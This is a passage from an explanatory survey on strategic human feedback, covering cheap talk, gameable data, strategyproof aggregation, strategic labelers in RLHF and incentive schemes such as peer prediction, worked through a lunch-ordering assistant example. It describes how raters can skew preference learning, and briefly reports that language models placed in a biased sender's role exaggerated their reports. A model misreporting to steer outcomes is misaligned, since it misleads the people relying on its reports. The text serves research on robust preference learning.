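If the assistant takes reports literally, Dana adds her 10 points. When the true share is 40%, she says 50% and gets the order she wants. An assistant that knows her bias can subtract 10 points and recover the 40%, but this works only until Dana finds out and says 60% instead. The assistant then has to subtract 20 points, so she says 70%, and this continues until her reports reach the top of the scale. The assistant can't rely on any exact report, because if "50%" reliably made it order 50%, Dana would say "50%"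 when the truth was 40%.

A vague report can still be truthful. Crawford and Sobel look for equilibria, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, and show that the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. With $b=0.1$ there are at most two intervals, "under 30%" and "over 30%", and the assistant orders the middle of the one Dana names, 15% or 65%. If the true share is exactly 30%, Dana wants 40%, which is 25 points from both orders, so she is indifferent. Below 30% she prefers the order of 15%, and above 30% she prefers 65%, so she has no reason to lie about which side the truth is on.

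The same reasoning gives the intervals for any bias. Take a boundary $t$ with an interval of length $\ell$ below it and one of length $\ell'$ above it. The two orders are $t-\ell/2$ and $t+\ell'/2$, and Dana's ideal $t+b$ has to lie halfway between them, so

$$\ell'=\ell+4b.$$

Each interval is $4b$ longer than the one below it, so high reports are the vaguest when the sender wants a high estimate. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) show in *Truthful AI Advisors* that, in this version of the game, $N$ intervals fit only if $2bN(N-1)<1$. That allows at most seven messages at $b=0.01$ and two at $b=0.1$. From $b=0.25$ upwards only one message remains, and it conveys nothing. Even when more messages are possible, there is also an equilibrium in which Dana's reports carry no information and the assistant ignores them.

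The assistant often does better by believing Dana's exaggerations. The table gives its mean squared error. If it ignored Dana and always ordered 50%, its error would be 0.083.

| Dana's bias | Messages that survive | Error in the best equilibrium | Error if the assistant takes reports literally | Error if it does so only up to a cap of $1-b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
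| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.052 | 0.042 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.075 |

At $b=0.1$, believing Dana makes the order wrong by 10 points, but suspicion removes nearly all the detail from what she says, which does three times as much damage. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) makes the same comparison, using a result from *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) that a decision-maker should delegate to a better-informed agent instead of asking for advice, as long as their interests don't differ too much relative to the uncertainty. Taking Dana literally amounts to letting her decide. At $b=0.4$ her interests differ too much, and the assistant would do better to ignore her.

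The assistant's suspicion hurts Dana too. Her expected loss is 0.041 in the two-message equilibrium, but it would be only 0.01 if she could commit to telling the truth and the assistant believed her.

The last column shows the best the assistant can do if it fixes its rule in advance, a solution Ottaviani and Squintani credit to Holmström. The assistant orders whatever Dana says, up to a cap of 90% when $b=0.1$. When Dana says 50%, the assistant can infer that the truth is 40% and would do better to order that. But it has to keep to the rule, because if Dana expects it to break the rule, her reports become vague again.

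Literal belief looks worse when a learner pools many reports. Suppose the assistant serves many offices, each with a manager like Dana who cares only about her own office, and someone wants to know the average share across all of them. The literal assistant's average is about 9.5 points too high however many offices there are. The errors from vague reports cancel out, and with four or more offices the suspicious assistant has the more accurate average. (The next section deals with several raters who want different things from the same decision.)

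### When gaming takes effort

To game a measure, people usually have to do something that takes effort. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) cites documented cases of gaming in New York's high school exit exams, report cards for health providers, and pollution monitoring in China. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how much weight a decision-maker should give to data that people can manipulate.

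Suppose the assistant gives each member of staff an allowance for healthy food based on how much such food matters to them ($\theta$), which it estimates from their orders during a trial month. Someone who wants a bigger allowance can order more salads than they feel like eating. Suppose each extra unit of allowance is worth $\gamma$ to this person, and when they exaggerate by $e$, the unwanted salad makes them worse off by $e^2/2$. If the assistant multiplies reports by a weight $w$, exaggerating by $e$ gains them $w\gamma e$, so their best choice is $e=w\gamma$. People therefore exaggerate in proportion to $w$, the assistant's trust in their orders.

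The assistant can subtract the average amount of gaming, which leaves only the differences between people. Let $g$ be a person's $\gamma$ relative to the average, and measure $\theta$ from its average too. Then

$$\text{report}=\theta+wg,\qquad \text{estimate}=w\,(\theta+wg).$$

Suppose $\theta$ and $g$ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate misses the truth by $w^2g-(1-w)\theta$, so the expected squared error is

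$$(1-w)^2+w^4.$$

The first term is the loss from underreacting to real differences between people. The second is the effect of gaming on what the learner infers. It rises steeply with the weight because a higher weight leads people to game more and also increases the effect of any given amount of gaming.

| Weight $w$ | Error from underreacting | Error from gaming | Total error | Weight that would fit the resulting reports best |
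|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.313 | 0.80 |
| 0.59 | 0.168 | 0.121 | 0.289 | 0.74 |
| 0.68 | 0.101 | 0.217 | 0.318 | 0.68 |
| 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.410 | 0.450 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.50 |

Full trust is exactly as bad as no trust in this example. A developer can still easily end up with full trust, a weight of 1, because that weight is right for data that people produced before they had any reason to game the learner.

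The last column comes from an ordinary regression of $\theta$ on the reports, which gives a weight of $1/(1+w^2)$. It shows what happens if the developers start with a weight of 1 and keep retraining. People respond by gaming, and the best fit to the new data is 0.5. The developers switch to that weight, so people game less, and the next fit is 0.8, then 0.61, then 0.73. The weight eventually settles at the equilibrium of 0.68, the solution of $w^3+w=1$, where refitting no longer changes it.

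A weight of 0.59, the solution of $2w^3+w=1$, gives the smallest error, 0.289, compared with 0.318 at the equilibrium weight. Frankel and Kartik prove that, in their model, a learner that can commit to a weight in advance should always give gameable data less weight than it has in equilibrium, and less than the weight that would best fit the resulting reports.

### Why the commitment helps and why it is hard to keep

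At 0.68 the weight already fits the reports as well as possible. Lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit, because fit changes very little near its best point. But people respond to the lower weight by gaming less, which improves the reports straight away. It's therefore worth lowering the weight until the added loss of fit from a further reduction equals the added benefit from better reports.

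At the equilibrium, gaming makes the reports less informative, so even the best use of them leaves an error of 0.318. At a weight of 0.59, the reports are more informative, and the best use of them would leave an error of 0.258. But the assistant gives these reports less weight than is optimal, which adds 0.031 and brings the error to 0.289.

That 0.031 is also what the assistant would gain by breaking the commitment. Once the reports are in, the gaming has already happened, so the assistant could cut its error by about a tenth by switching to a weight of 0.74. If it did this regularly, people would come to expect the higher weight and game their reports to match, and further refitting would take the weight back to 0.68. A learner that refits itself to the latest data breaks the commitment automatically. To keep it, the developers would have to hold the weight fixed even though their own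 tests showed that a higher one predicts better.

Competition makes this harder. In Frankel and Kartik's example, colleges use test scores to select students, and students decide how hard to study for the test based on the whole market. A single college that gives scores less weight therefore barely changes how students prepare, and it selects its own students less accurately. Frankel and Kartik expect competing colleges to end up at the equilibrium weight, and suggest that the outcome could improve if a government intervened. The same would apply to several companies that train on ratings from a shared pool of raters, if no single company had much influence over how the raters behave.

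Where a designer does have such influence, the method can be practical. According to Frankel and Kartik, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* shows how to estimate the committed rule from data on several behaviours at once, and demonstrates the method's value in a field experiment.

### If lying is cheaper or more expensive

The two models give different answers partly because Dana gives up nothing by lying, while the staff have to eat the salad. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) connects the two cases by adding to the cheap-talk game a cost that grows with the size of the lie. The cost might come from random audits with penalties, the work of falsifying evidence, or a dislike of lying.

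Suppose it costs Dana $k e^2$ to exaggerate by $e$, and suppose for the moment that the scale has no top. If the assistant subtracts a fixed amount from every report, adding a little more to the report raises the order by just as much. Near the true share this is worth $2b$ per unit to her, while the extra lie costs $2ke$ per unit. She stops when the two are equal, at

$$e=\frac{b}{k}.$$

With $b=0.1$ and $k=0.5$, she exaggerates by 20 points every time, and an assistant that knows both numbers gets exactly the right answer by subtracting 20. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) proves that equilibria of this kind exist under broad conditions. So the learner that knows the sender's bias and subtracts it works when lying carries a penalty, although it failed without one.

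But lying still burdens Dana, even though her lies now deceive nobody. She can't stop, because if she told the truth, the assistant would still subtract 20 points and order too little. The learner will also discount an honest rater's reports if it treats her as a typical exaggerator.

When the rating scale has a maximum, subtracting the expected exaggeration works only for low reports. Kartik shows that senders with high values bunch together on the highest messages because they have no room left to exaggerate. Many people with different true ratings would therefore give five stars, so the learner can infer less from a top rating than from a middling one. Bunching shrinks and reports approach the truth as lying does more harm to the sender. As that harm falls towards zero, bunching spreads and reports become extremely inflated.

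In Frankel and Kartik's model, making gaming harder reduces the error more than commitment does. If exaggerating is twice as hard, people exaggerate half as much at any given weight, and the error becomes $(1-w)^2+w^4/4$. The equilibrium error then falls from 0.318 to 0.152 without commitment, whereas commitment alone lowers it only to 0.289. This is a strong argument for audits where a developer can afford them.

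Frankel and Kartik's results suggest that a learner with several channels should reduce its trust most in the ones that are easiest to game. In their example, if the length of someone's credit history is harder to manipulate than how much of their credit they are using, a credit score should give relatively more weight to the length and less to the usage. For the lunch assistant, a month of orders should keep more of its weight than a star rating that takes one click.

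### If the learner doesn't know the motives

Dana's assistant knew her bias exactly. In Frankel and Kartik's model the learner knows only how motives vary across people, and this variation is what causes the damage. If everyone had the same $\gamma$, they would all exaggerate by the same amount, the assistant would subtract it, and it could trust the reports fully. Large but uniform gaming can therefore do less harm than moderate gaming by only some of the staff. (A scale with a top is again an exception. Frankel and Kartik find that even people with identical motives then bunch at the maximum, and that trusting the reports less still helps.)

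Uncertainty about a person's motives does less damage to statements against their interest than to statements that serve it, even when liars choose when to lie. Ottaviani and Squintani describe a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the sender may or may not want a higher estimate. In that model, low reports are fully informative and only high reports become vague.

The sender may also know less than the learner thinks. A rater who never formed an opinion can still send a confident report. *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) shows that uncertainty about whether the sender knows anything can sometimes leave the receiver, here the learner, better off.

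The worked example also assumed that gaming is unrelated to the truth. Frankel and Kartik suggest that this assumption often fails for online shops, where sellers who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. Gaming then makes bad products look more like good ones. If gaming is mild, the true differences are larger than the reported ones, and the best weight can be above 1. The committed weight is still below every positive equilibrium weight, whatever the correlation. Commitment can also help much more than in the worked example. With a strong negative correlation and the right amount of gaming, the equilibrium is about as bad as ignoring the data, while the committed rule is almost perfect.

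The advice to lower the learner's trust applies when its only goal is to infer $\theta$ and gaming is just a nuisance. But someone who eats three unwanted salads to get a larger allowance may care more about the allowance, and that could be useful information for a learner meant to satisfy people. Frankel and Kartik let the learner aim for a mixture of $\theta$ and $\gamma$. In the worked example, once $\gamma$ makes up more than 38% of the mixture, the learner should trust the reports *more* than at equilibrium, because stronger incentives reveal who is most willing to game. Before lowering the learner's trust, a designer therefore has to decide whether the effort people put into gaming is evidence of what they want.

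### If the sender misjudges the learner

Both models assume that the sender knows how the learner treats reports. Ottaviani and Squintani relax this assumption. In their model, the receiver is credulous with probability $\alpha$ and takes reports literally. Otherwise it is sophisticated and works out what they really mean. Dana can't tell which kind of assistant she has, and if the scale has no upper limit, she exaggerates by $b/\alpha$. At that point, exaggerating slightly more would benefit her if the assistant is sophisticated but would push a credulous one too far past what she wants, and the two effects cancel.

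With $b=0.1$ and even odds, Dana adds 20 points, twice her actual bias. On the ordinary scale from 0 to 100%, she does this for true shares up to 76% and reports 100% above that. The sophisticated assistant subtracts the 20 points and has a mean squared error of about 0.001, compared with 0.031 when Dana was sure the assistant was sophisticated. Her uncertainty therefore helps the sophisticated assistant a great deal, but it hurts the credulous one, whose error rises to 0.035 from the 0.009 it had when Dana knew it would believe her.

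Ottaviani and Squintani find that as the share of credulous receivers falls, the range of fully informative reports shrinks and both kinds of receiver do worse on average. They find that reducing the sender's bias is safer than making receivers more suspicious, because it makes more of the reports informative. For human feedback, that would mean paying raters in a way that gives them no stake in the answer.

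Some senders don't think ahead. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues put language models in Dana's position, the models usually announced the true number plus their bias. A receiver can subtract the bias, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. The same correction works for people who exaggerate this way. A later section looks at how people behave when they know that a system is learning from them.

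In Frankel and Kartik's model, people who don't know that their reports affect their allowance have no reason to distort them. Full trust is then exactly right, and a learner that has committed to a weight of 0.59 has an error of 0.168 for no benefit. That error matters, but it is much smaller than the error of 1.0 from full trust when everyone knows the rule. The developers can't expect people to stay unaware for long if the allowances visibly depend on the salads.

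## Aggregation rules that give several raters a reason to tell the truth

When a learner bases one decision on several people's reports, the way it combines them determines how much each person can gain by lying. Suppose five colleagues tell the lunch assistant how spicy a shared curry should be. Four honestly say 4, and the fifth, Ben, wants 6. If the assistant takes the average, Ben gets 4.4 by telling the truth and 5.2 by saying 10. If the scale has no top, he can say 14 and get exactly 6.

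The assistant could trust Ben less, or it could use the median, the middle report when all five stand in order.

| Ben's report | Average with equal weights | Average with Ben at half weight | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (honest) | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4 |
| 14 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 4 |
| 22 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 4 |

Halving Ben's weight only raises the report he needs from 14 to 22, because he adjusts to the trust he expects, like Dana in the last section. Lower trust limits the damage only if the scale has a maximum. On a scale from 0 to 10, it lowers the highest result he can get from 5.2 to 4.7. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) gives the example of a user who rates answers 0 or 10 to pull the overall rating towards their real opinion.

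The other four can offset this by exaggerating in the other direction. If Ben says 10 and each of them says 2.5, the average is 4, and nobody can do better by changing only their own report. The curry is now as spicy as the majority wants, but an assistant that believes the reports will infer that four people like mild food and one wants it as hot as possible. Exaggeration can therefore distort the inferred goals badly even when it has little effect on the decision.

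Under the median, Ben has no reason to exaggerate. A rater who wants a level above the median can move it only by reporting a level below it, which lowers the median. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that rules of this kind are strategyproof, meaning that no one gains by misreporting, whatever the others do. This holds if each person has one favourite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it. Even a group that coordinates can't make all its members better off by lying.

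However, the median ignores how strongly people feel. If each person's loss is the squared distance between the chosen level and their favourite, the total loss is 4.0 at the median but 3.2 at 4.4, the average of the honest reports.

### Why no rule works for all preferences

The median works because each person has a favorite level of spiciness and likes other levels less the further they are from it in either direction. If people may instead rank the outcomes in any order, and three or more outcomes can win, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that only a dictatorship ensures nobody can ever gain by misreporting. A dictatorship is a rule that always follows the same person's choice.

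Ordinary voting can give people a reason to vote dishonestly. Suppose two colleagues vote for pizza, two for salad and one for soup, and the assistant tosses a coin to break ties. If the soup lover prefers salad to pizza, they do better to vote for salad, which then wins, than to vote for soup and leave the result to the coin. With only two options, nobody has a reason to vote for the one they like less, which is why the theorem applies only when there are at least three options.

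Lotteries don't help much. The assistant could draw a name at random and order that person's favourite. This rule is strategyproof, meaning that no one can gain by lying. But Gibbard proved in 1978 that every strategyproof lottery is a mixture of rules that consider only two outcomes and rules that let one person choose.

### Lying about options nobody wants

Collecting comparisons instead of numerical reports, as RLHF does, doesn't protect the learner from misreporting. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that standard preference learning implicitly follows a voting rule called the *Borda count* when raters differ in ways the data doesn't record. Under this rule, each rater gives an option one point for every other option they rank below it. They conclude that raters have an incentive to misreport.

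Suppose three colleagues rank four lunches. Two of them prefer pizza, then salad, soup and curry. The third prefers salad, then pizza, soup and curry. If everyone is honest, pizza gets 8 points and salad 7. If the third colleague instead ranks pizza last, pizza drops to 6 points and salad wins with 7. This colleague still truthfully ranked salad above pizza, and lied only by placing pizza below soup and curry. An audit of the salad–pizza comparison would therefore find no lie, since all three answered it honestly and pizza won two to one.

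Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score, which makes disagreement between raters visible. In their experiments, this method made chatbots considerably harder to trick into giving harmful answers. However, a wide distribution doesn't show whether the disagreement is honest.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that if raters can misreport only which option they prefer, and not how strongly, RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule that settles each issue by its own vote. In the lunch example, the issues weren't separate, because answers about soup and curry decided between salad and pizza. Noisy raters can also misreport how strongly they prefer an option by changing how often they pick it, because the reward model treats that frequency as strength of preference. The gap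 between RLHF and the strategyproof rule shrinks exponentially as raters become more decisive.

### When people live with their own demonstrations

People can manipulate demonstrations just as they can manipulate votes. In the multi-principal assistance games of Fickinger and colleagues, the robot first watches each person's demonstrations, then tries to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. Gibbard's theorem applies if people care mainly about what the robot does after the demonstrations.

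One might hope that a useful lie would be hard to compute, but Fickinger and colleagues show in a second paper that it's easy for a common type of learner. This learner matches the average features of the demonstrations, such as how spicy the food is. If there are $N$ demonstrators and person $i$ wants the features $\phi_i^*$, the best false demonstration comes as close as possible to

$$N\phi_i^*-\sum_{j\ne i}\phi_j,$$

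where $\phi_j$ is what person $j$ demonstrates. With the curry numbers, this is $5\times6-4\times4=14$, the exaggeration Ben needed. The formula does require him to know what the others will demonstrate. In a small simulated grid, the best strategy for one simulated person was to be honest when the other person had similar goals and to mislead when the other wanted something quite different.

Raters have less reason to lie when their demonstrations also affect them directly. Suppose Ben values pizza at 0.5, soup at 0.4 and salad at 0.1, and his two colleagues have cast one vote each for soup and salad. If he votes honestly for pizza, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to him on average. If he votes for soup, soup wins, which is worth 0.4, so he lies. Now suppose he votes by ordering his own lunch, which he has to eat, and he cares equally about this lunch and the one the assistant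 will order. Honesty is now worth $0.5+0.33=0.83$ and lying only $0.4+0.4=0.80$. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that, for three voters and three options, this reduces the share of possible preferences that give someone a reason to lie from one third to one ninth.

They also give a condition that removes the incentive to lie. Let $\beta$ be how much a person cares about their own demonstration relative to the robot's later behaviour (here it isn't a measure of trust). If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to $M$, no rule gives a person a reason to lie once $\beta>M$. For a single choice, this is because a false demonstration loses the person at least 1 point, weighted by $\beta$, and the robot's later behaviour can gain them at most $M$ points.

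This condition is hard to meet. On a 10-point scale, the staff would have to care more than ten times as much about the lunches they order themselves as about the ones the assistant will order. If that meant ordering for themselves more than ten times as often, they would have little need for an assistant. When rewards can take any value, the threshold also rises as a person's best and second-best options get closer. In the simulated grid, the strategic demonstrator became honest only when $\beta$ was above 100. For a paid rater who compares chatbot answers and never sees them again, $\beta$ is close to zero.

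Fickinger and colleagues sketch another scheme that extracts more information. People take turns ordering, and the robot serves an order only the first time that person makes it. Impatient people therefore order their favourites first, which reveals a full ranking. A dish earns more points the earlier someone orders it. The robot then draws a dish in a lottery weighted by points, though it may also stop early and pick one at random. With $m$ dishes, the best dish is better than the expected result by at most a factor on the order of $\sqrt{m\log m}$. This guarantee is weak, since the expression is about 21 for 100 dishes.

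### One strategic labeler

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask how much strategic raters can damage RLHF and what it would take to stop them. In their model, $k$ raters each compare pairs of options. The learner estimates each rater's reward as a weighted sum of known features and tries to maximise the raters' average reward.

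Suppose Ben cares only about price and Dana only about health. Menu A scores 0.5 on cheapness and 0.5 on healthiness, while menu B scores 0.75 on cheapness and 0 on healthiness. If both are honest, A wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. If Ben claims to dislike healthy food as much as Dana likes it, their health scores cancel and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5, which raises Ben's own reward from 0.5 to 0.75. Kleine Buening and colleagues use these numbers to show that lying can pay off under an existing method that maximises total reward. They also show that the same kind of lie can work against a method designed to protect the worst-off labeler.

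The harm to the others can be much greater if the liar picks a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose four colleagues each get a reward of 1 from restaurant A and nothing from restaurant B, while Ben gets nothing from A and 0.01 from B. Only B has blue napkins. If Ben reports a reward of 4.1 for blue napkins, the assistant compares 4.1 with 4 and books B, and the real total drops from 4 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar example to prove that a single strategic labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

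Ben can do this without a numerical scale. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an honest rater who prefers an option by 1 picks it 73% of the time, and one who prefers it by 4.1 picks it 98% of the time. Ben therefore only has to choose the blue napkins almost every time, while his honest colleagues choose their favorite less consistently. The example relies on the others having mild preferences compared with the strongest report the learner accepts. A tighter cap on each person's influence would have protected them, but it would also override people whose strong preferences are honest.

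A strategyproof rule, which removes every incentive to lie, can be nearly as bad. Suppose five colleagues each have a different favorite dish, worth 1 to them, and all of them like soup almost as much but get practically nothing from any other dish. Choosing soup gives a total value of nearly 5. But a strategyproof rule has to follow one person's choice, restrict itself to two dishes, or mix such rules at random, so it can't reliably choose soup. If it follows one person's choice, the total is about 1.

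Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove the general result. On a scale where the best possible result is 1, any strategyproof method loses at least

$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

in the worst case. With 5 labelers that is 80%, and with 100 it is 99%. More data doesn't help, because the loss comes from the rule itself. Still, this is a statement about the least favourable preferences, and a real group may have preferences that are much easier to combine.

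### The pessimistic median

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept a small remaining incentive to lie. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps (an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best explains a labeler's answers):

1. Estimate how much weight each labeler puts on each feature.
2. Allow for error by drawing a region of plausible weights around each estimate.
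3. Take the median of the labelers' weights separately for each feature, for every combination of plausible weights.
4. Choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The method relies on the strong assumption that the combinations of features the learner can achieve form a *hyperrectangle*, a box with any number of dimensions. In the lunch case, the assistant has to be able to set price and healthiness independently. Its choice then depends only on whether the median weight on each feature is positive or negative. If Ben likes cheap food, exaggerating how much he likes it can't change the sign of the median in his favour, and pretending to dislike it can only hurt him.

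The argument fails if features trade off against each other. Suppose the assistant can choose only between the two menus above and knows everyone's reported weights exactly.

| | Weight on cheapness | Weight on healthiness |
|---|---|---|
| First colleague | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second colleague | 0.5 | 2 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.4 |
| Median if Ben is honest | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Median if Ben denies caring about health | 0.5 | 0 |

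Ben prefers menu B, which is worth 0.75 to him, to menu A, which is worth 0.70. If the reports are honest, the median weights score A at 0.45 and B at 0.375. If he denies any interest in health, they score B at 0.375 and A at 0.25. He can't change the weight on cheapness, so he gets B by lying about healthiness. A chatbot developer would have to check whether, for example, answers can be shorter without being less complete.

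Under the assumption, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove two bounds. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the data covers the options, these are

$$\text{gain from lying}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},\qquad
\text{loss of average reward}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of comparisons per labeler. Some incentive to lie remains because an estimation error can change the sign of a median. Four times as many comparisons from each labeler halves the bound on this incentive. The comparisons also have to cover every kind of behaviour the learner could adopt, and not only the best one, since a liar might push it anywhere.

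Under the second bound, adding labelers also requires more comparisons from each one. If the number of labelers doubles, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the last term from growing, so the total amount of data rises eightfold.

The $\sqrt{d/k}$ term also depends on the median approaching the average as the group grows, which doesn't happen when preferences are lopsided. Suppose 80% of the staff mildly dislike spicy food, with a weight of −1, and 20% love it, with a weight of 6. The average weight is +0.4, so spicy food gives the higher total reward, but the median stays at −1 however many people the assistant asks.

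*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) studies groups that each want the chatbot to give their favourite answer as often as possible. Its method isn't strategyproof, but it also limits how much groups can gain by lying. Each group does best by naming its favourite truthfully, and can gain only a limited amount by lying about the other answers.

A developer might instead train an aggregation rule and then search by computer for lies that would benefit a rater. An and Du warn that such a search can miss the lie that benefits the rater most, so a rule that looks safe in training can fail against a more determined liar.

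### Weights that depend on accuracy

A learner can give people something to lose by lying, instead of changing what they can achieve by it. Hao and Duan make each rater's weight depend on the rater's past accuracy, and they develop the idea further in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026).

Suppose raters state the probability that a new restaurant will deliver on time, and the assistant later observes whether it did. It then multiplies each rater's weight by

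$$1-\alpha\,(\text{report}-\text{outcome})^2,$$

where the outcome is 1 or 0 and $\alpha$ sets how fast weights change. With several questions per round, it uses the average squared error.

Squared error rewards honesty. Say a rater believes that the probability is 0.7. An honest report has an expected squared error of $0.7\times0.3^2+0.3\times0.7^2=0.21$. A report of 1 has an expected squared error of 0.30, because it is completely wrong 30% of the time. For any belief $p$ and report $r$,

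$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=p(1-p)+(r-p)^2,$$

which is smallest when $r=p$.

Other measures that look reasonable encourage raters to exaggerate. Under absolute error, a rater who believes an outcome has a probability of 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42 if they report 0.7, but only 0.30 if they report 1. In an example from Hao and Duan, a rater gets a weight of 1 if their error is at most 0.2, 0.5 if it is larger but at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A rater who believes the probability is 0.6 has an expected weight of 0.3 if they report 0.6 and 0.6 if they report 0.8. Hao and Duan also show that Hedge, a standard algorithm for weighting experts, can reward dishonest reports even though it uses squared error, because it applies an exponential function to the error.

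Their rule also finds good raters over time. With $N$ raters, $T$ rounds and a suitable $\alpha$, its total squared error exceeds that of the best single rater by at most $3\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$. For 5 raters and 500 rounds, that's an average excess of at most 0.12 per round. A version in which only one rater reports per round has a similar guarantee but learns more slowly.

The weights can respond slowly to changes. With the same settings, a newcomer with a tenth of an established rater's weight and a squared error 0.1 lower may need up to 430 rounds to overtake that rater. The delay would be similar if an established rater became less accurate.

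One of the scheme's two premises is that the learner later observes the outcome. The 2024 paper assumes that customers' experience will reveal which answer was better. The 2026 paper concentrates on factual questions, such as whether a road is congested, which detectors in the road surface can settle afterwards. No detector can settle whether an office should value health over price. The scheme can tolerate some random error in how the outcome is checked. If the check is wrong 10% of the time, a rater who believes the probability is 0.7 does best to report 0.66. But if the check has a consistent bias, raters will learn to predict the biased result.

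The other premise is that raters care about their weight and not about the decision. Ben wants hot curry, and weight is useful to him only as a way to get it, so he could report honestly for months to build up a high weight and then use it on the one decision that matters to him. Even a rater who does care about weight may care about their *share* of the total, and the proof covers only the weight itself. This seems to matter little. With two raters who start with equal weights, $\alpha=0.4$ and the other rater reporting 1, a rater who believes 0.5 does best to report about 0.51.

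The second premise also explains why sources seem to disagree about whether the median is truthful. Hao and Duan (2024) say it isn't, because their raters gain influence by being the median and so all converge on the same report, whatever they believe. Moulin's raters only want the result to be close to their favourite, so they have no reason to converge. Whether a rule encourages honesty therefore depends on what the raters want.

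### Charging people for their influence

Payments can also make lying unprofitable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals to adapt Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments to training language models. Under VCG, people report how much each outcome is worth to them, and anyone whose report changes the decision pays an amount equal to the loss that the change causes the others.

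Suppose pizza is worth €1 to each of Ben's four colleagues, and salad is worth €3 to Ben. If everyone is honest, they get pizza. If Ben claims that salad is worth €5 to him, they get salad, but he has to pay the €4 his colleagues lose, for a meal worth €3 to him. If salad really were worth €5 to him, he would gain €1 by saying so.

Relying on payments assumes that people can pay and that money measures what matters to them, and it gives richer people more influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, so they designed a method without them.

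Two colluders can defeat VCG. Say Ben and a friend each value salad at €1 but both claim €5. Salad wins by €10 to €4. Without Ben's report, his friend's €5 would still have beaten the others' €4, so Ben's report didn't change the outcome and he pays nothing. His friend pays nothing for the same reason.

### Questions with known answers

A simpler method is to mix in "golden questions", whose answers the developer already knows, and pay raters a bonus for getting them right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tested this with 90 raters from Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. For half of them, the golden questions were real comparisons in which an existing reward model gave one answer a probability above 99.99%. Raters who got all their golden questions right were also more accurate on the other questions. This shows golden questions help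 identify careful raters, but comparing those who passed with those who failed can't show that the bonus made anyone more careful.

Suppose raters earn a bonus for passing two golden questions, each with two possible answers. A rater who clicks at random passes both 25% of the time, and a careful rater who is right 95% of the time passes both about 90% of the time. Being careful therefore raises the chance of earning the bonus by about 65 percentage points, so the bonus has to be worth at least about one and a half times the extra effort.

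The method assumes that raters can't tell which questions are golden. If they share a list of the golden questions, they can answer those correctly and click at random on the rest. Golden questions also do little to stop someone who wants to steer the result. Developers choose them because the answer is clear, so Ben can answer them all honestly and lie only on close questions, where his lies affect the result most.

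### Paying raters for what their answers predict

When nobody knows the right answer, a developer can compare raters with each other. The simplest way is to pay two raters when they agree, but this discourages honest minority views. Say 80% of the staff like a restaurant, and someone who dislikes it thinks there is a 40% chance that a random colleague dislikes it too. By that estimate, an honest answer has a 40% chance of matching the colleague's, while a lie has a 60% chance.

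*Peer prediction* corrects this. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) credits the method to Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser. It pays raters according to how well their answers predict a peer's answer. In one version, which Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use to train and evaluate language models, the score is

$$\ln P(\text{peer's answer}\mid\text{your answer})-\ln P(\text{peer's answer}).$$

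For the restaurant, the scores are:

| Your answer | Peer says "like" | Peer says "dislike" |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.06 | −0.29 |
| Dislike | −0.29 | 0.69 |

Agreement on "dislike" earns much more because it is less likely to happen by chance. If the peer is honest, someone who dislikes the restaurant can now expect to earn 0.10 by being honest and lose 0.08 by lying.

To set these scores, the developer has to know how people's opinions are related. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, name this requirement as one of the two main weaknesses of the original method. The other is that dishonest equilibria often pay more than honesty. In the restaurant example, honest raters earn an average of about 0.03. If they all agree to say "dislike" every time, each earns 0.69, and no single rater can earn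 more by answering differently.

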